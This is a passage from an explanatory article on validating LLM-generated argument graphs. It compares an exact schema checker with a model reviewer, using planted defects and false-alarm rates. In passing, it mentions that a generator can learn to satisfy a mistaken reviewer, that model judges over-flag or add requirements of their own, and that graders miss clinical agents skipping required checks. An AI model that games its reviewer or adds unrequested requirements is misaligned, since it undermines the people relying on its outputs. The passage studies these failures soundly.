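The last three lines are arguments, which link premises to a conclusion. In `a2`, the statement `s4` is an exception, which blocks the step from a premise to the conclusion without denying either. Unbreakable bulbs would still contain toxins, but the toxins would no longer be a reason to stop selling them.

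Bąba and Chudziak converted the human-made graphs to a schema based on Carneades, Gordon, Prakken and Walton's formal model of argument. In this schema, each statement has a proof standard, such as "beyond reasonable doubt", which sets how strong the case for it must be. Each argument has a scheme, which names the pattern of reasoning, such as argument from expert opinion. The corpus contains no proof standards or schemes, so the conversion program filled them in mechanically.

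### The three exact checks

The validator first checks the graph against the schema, which requires certain fields and restricts some to a fixed list of values. It then searches the source for the text of every statement. `s2` above would fail this search because the original has "up to five milligrams of mercury". As with the quotations from AI agents' transcripts, a match confirms only that the words appear in the source.

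The third check, graph traversal, follows the links. It finds duplicate identifiers, references to items that don't exist, disconnected statements and cycles. Suppose a model adds this argument to the graph:

`a4  s3 supports s1`

Now the toxins are a reason to stop selling the bulbs, and the call to stop selling them is a reason to believe they contain toxins. Each field is still valid, and constrained decoding can't rule out such cycles. The traversal finds this one by keeping a list of the statements on its current path:

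1. Start at `s2`. The path is `s2`.
2. `s2` supports `s1`. The path is `s2`, `s1`.
3. `s1` supports `s3`. The path is `s2`, `s1`, `s3`.
4. `s3` supports `s1`, which is already on the path, so `s1` and `s3` form a cycle.

Without `a4`, the path would end at `s3`, and the program would go back and try any links it had not yet followed. It must look for repeats only on the current path, because two routes can lead to the same statement without forming a cycle. For example, if the mercury supported two separate claims that each supported `s3`, the program would reach `s3` twice. The test graphs are all trees, so they would not show whether a validator mistook this for a cycle.

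A simpler rule works for reasoning that has a fixed order. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) checks written reasoning step by step and allows each step to use only earlier ones, which makes cycles impossible. This rule doesn't suit argumentative texts, because the main claim can come before or after the statements that support it. Peldszus and Stede found the main claim in the first fifth of 48 texts and the last fifth of 27.

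### Planting errors to test the checks

In mutation testing, software engineers check a program's tests by making small deliberate changes to the program and seeing whether the tests fail. Bąba and Chudziak did the same with argument graphs. They made 404 copies of the 112 original graphs, introduced one defect into each copy, and gave the copies and the originals to both checkers.

The model reviewer was Gemini 3.7 Flash. Its prompt used the role description of a reviewer from an earlier system and explained how exceptions work. It judged every graph three times, for a total of 1,548 calls. These are its results on the faulty copies, with counts derived from the published rates:

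| Defect | Faulty graphs | Found at least once | Found all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required field removed | 111 | 107 (96%) | 103 (93%) |
| Duplicate identifier | 111 | 111 (100%) | 111 (100%) |
| Reference to a missing item | 112 | 112 (100%) | 112 (100%) |
| Cycle in the support links | 70 | 68 (97%) | 68 (97%) |

The validator had to find all 404 defects, because Bąba and Chudziak had defined them as violations of its rules. They discarded a 405th copy because the validator reported a different kind of fault from the one they had intended. The perfect score shows that the program works as designed, but not how many of a model's real errors the rules would catch. The test also did not exercise part of the validator, since no copy had altered wording or a disconnected statement.

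The reviewer scored well on cycles, considering that it had to combine several links to find one. But the graphs had only three to ten statements, and each copy had only one defect. Bąba and Chudziak cite earlier research in which models got worse at graph problems as the graphs grew, and they suspect that their own graphs were too small to show this. They also tested only one corpus, one schema and one reviewer model.

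Graphs that models draw themselves can have many more faults. *ARCHE* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) asked ten models to turn the introductions of 70 scientific articles into graphs of deductions, inductions and inferences to an explanation. A script checked the graphs for faults such as cycles, unconnected statements and invalid links, and 53–83% of the first drafts needed repair, depending on the model. A panel of three models judged only 37–87% of the structurally valid steps correct, depending on the type of reasoning and the model that drew the graph.

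### Objections to correct graphs

The reviewer flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs (9.8%), and its verdict changed between identical requests on 6.2% of the 112. The validator flagged none, and its verdict on each graph never changed.

The figure of 11 leaves out objections to the mechanically assigned values. Of the reviewer's 261 objections, 218 were about schemes, and most of those were justified because the conversion program had assigned the schemes without using the text. Some of the other objections may also be defensible. In a trial, three trained annotators reached an agreement of 0.83 on the corpus's graphs, where 1 is perfect, so some different readings are possible.

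Exceptions seem to have caused some of the false alarms. The published rates imply that the reviewer flagged 8 of the 58 graphs with exceptions and 3 of the 54 without. Chance could explain that difference, but one of the reviewer's fault labels was `self_defeating_exception`. The reviewer had treated a premise that blocks an argument as one that supports it. Misreading the light-bulb graph this way would turn `a2` into "Shops should stop selling the bulbs because they are unbreakable", which makes no sense even though the graph is right.

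False alarms matter most when real defects are rare. Suppose 50 of a project's 1,000 new graphs have a structural defect. At the rates in this study, the reviewer would flag about 49 of the 50, along with 93 of the 950 sound graphs, so only about a third of the flagged graphs would have a defect. A repair loop would then send the 93 sound graphs back to the generator to be changed. Some would probably get worse, as happened to correct answers in the Old English study, but Bąba and Chudziak did not measure this.

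The reviewer was also much slower, with a median time of 2.76 seconds per graph compared with about a millisecond for the validator. At that rate, the reviewer needs only about five minutes for 112 graphs, but checking a million graphs one at a time would take it about 32 days, compared with about 17 minutes for the validator.

Other model reviewers have different error rates. In *PROBE* (2026), a model judged whether AI agents had broken a policy. It reported violations in 77% of 207 cases, while people found them in 20%. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that models add requirements of their own, such as specific wording, which may explain such strictness. But *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, cites a model that was too lenient with mathematics. It accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones.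 A project therefore has to measure how often its own reviewer rejects correct annotations and how often it misses defects. Planting defects is an easy way to measure the second.

### The requirement that no check covered

In a second experiment, Gemini received the human-made structure of each text and filled in the remaining fields. The schema had closed lists for the type of statement, the proof standard and whether an argument supports or attacks its conclusion. The scheme field accepted any text. Gemini had an informal instruction to use the philosopher Douglas Walton's taxonomy, but the schema did not list his schemes.

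In fields with a closed list of values, the model never gave a value outside the list across 576 statements and 385 arguments. In the scheme field, it gave invalid values for 27 arguments, which affected 24 of the 112 graphs (21%). Another 32 values were real schemes in a non-standard form. Two of the invalid values named a kind of link instead of a kind of reasoning. `undercutter_argument` is a type of attack in another theory, and `argument_from_convergent_evidence` describes how premises connect to a conclusion.

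Bąba and Chudziak conclude that neither instrument could have caught these errors, because the validator had no list and the reviewer had no criterion. This is clearly true of the validator but less certain for the reviewer, which had made many justified objections to schemes in the first experiment. Bąba and Chudziak don't report running the reviewer on these graphs. A model that learned Walton's taxonomy in training might well reject `undercutter_argument`, although a project couldn't rely on that.

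They also don't state whether software enforced the closed lists while the model was writing. If it did, the model could not have broken them, and the absence of violations is little evidence of how well it follows instructions. The result for a project is the same either way, because declaring the values kept invalid ones out of the data.

A requirement that appears only in prose is not checked, as with the severity levels for IT support tickets. To avoid this, a project can record which rule or person checks each requirement in its guidelines. Here, the schema needed a list of schemes, and a table of variants could have converted the 32 non-standard forms automatically. The list should also include "none of these", because constrained decoding could otherwise turn an invalid scheme into a valid but wrong one, as in the news topics example.

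Planted errors can also expose a missing rule. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 errors in records of AI agents working with patient data. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of them but missed all 38 cases in which an agent placed an order without first looking up the required laboratory result. The grader checked the orders and answers but not the steps that led to them. A stricter rule-based checker that required the look-up caught all 38.

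### What a model reviewer can judge

Ghafouri also gave the records to six open models and counted an error as found if most of them flagged it. These are some of the results:

| Planted error | Cases | Rule-based checker | Majority of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Reported value contradicts the record | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
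| Real code for the wrong test, drug or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| All eight types of error | 416 | 71% | 87% |

The checker missed every wrong code because all the codes were real, while the models could compare each code with the task. Using both methods raised detection to 97%. The models wrongly flagged 1–14% of the correct records, depending on the model. The checker flagged none of them, but only because Ghafouri had removed any records that failed it.

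The models needed the evidence to do this well. Given only the task and the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records and could not distinguish them from the faulty ones. Even with the evidence, they sometimes identified an error and still judged the record "safe". Ghafouri read 40 explanations for "safe" verdicts, and nine of them stated that a reported value contradicted the patient's record.

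*Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (Nam, Jeong and Kim, 2026) found a much larger advantage for exact checks. Its programs caught all 27 errors planted in draft medical papers, while a model reviewer caught 11. But the reviewer was given only the text of the papers, and some errors were in the analysis code or the reference file. Others broke style conventions that a general reviewer wouldn't treat as errors. Excluding the style and code errors, the reviewer caught 9 of 13.

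The best case for a model reviewer of argument graphs comes from Bąba and Chudziak's *CAF-Gen* (2026), the system whose role description they reused. They had one model add Carneades features to graphs of 402 student essays and another review the result. The first model labelled one argument "Argument from Positive Consequences". The reviewer pointed out that the essay warned that people would have a hard time if they did not follow trends, and suggested "Argument from Negative Consequences". Both schemes are in Walton's taxonomy, so checking labels against that list would not have caught the error.

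The reviewer accepted 34.6% of the first drafts, and 91.3% of the essays had an accepted graph within five rounds. This rise is weak evidence of better graphs, since the same reviewer gave the feedback and decided which graphs passed, and a generator can learn to satisfy a reviewer that is wrong. The researchers compared the first and final graphs for ten essays and preferred the final one every time. They also found some of the feedback "debatable or overly strict".

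### The proposed order of checks

Bąba and Chudziak propose using the cheapest and most reliable instruments first:

1. Exact checks run on every graph. A violation blocks the graph, and the generator receives its exact location.
2. A solver, a program that works out which claims survive the attacks on them, runs on every graph that passes.
3. A model reviews how well the graph fits the text.
4. Models debate the cases that remain uncertain.
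5. People decide whatever the debate does not settle.

The solver would use van Gijzel and Prakken's (2012) translation of Carneades into a more general theory of argument. The solver could catch some errors that leave the graph's structure valid. Suppose a model records `a3` in the light-bulb graph as support instead of an attack. The graph then gives a reason to believe that the bulbs are unbreakable, so the exception blocks `a2` and the main claim fails. A text that defeats its own main claim is suspicious but possible, so the solver would flag the graph for the reviewer instead of rejecting it. If the model instead linked the mercury directly to the main claim, the claim would still hold and the solver would miss the error.

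The new arrangement is still mostly a proposal. The experiments tested the reviewer on structural defects, which the validator would handle instead. Bąba and Chudziak have not built the solver step, and they did not measure how well the reviewer judges schemes or whether it does better on graphs that have already passed the other checks.

The evidence for limiting debate comes from another of their papers, *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026). One model estimated whether one statement supported, attacked or had no link to another. Two models then argued for the two most likely answers, and a fourth decided. Macro F1 was 0.562 without debate and 0.561 when the models debated every pair. When they debated only the 14% of pairs on which the first model was least confident, macro F1 rose to 0.585. That gain may be overstated, because the researchers chose the confidence threshold on the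 same test data, which contained only 42 attacks.

The proposed order also makes mistakes in the exact rules more serious, because a graph that fails the first step never reaches the reviewer. Nam and colleagues' program made one such mistake when it wrongly reported that an analysis had left out a relevant factor. The program was designed for a table that grouped patients by exposure, but the study had grouped them by outcome. Bąba and Chudziak guarded against this by running their validator on all 112 human-made graphs first. Any new rule would need the same test, preferably on larger graphs that are not all trees.
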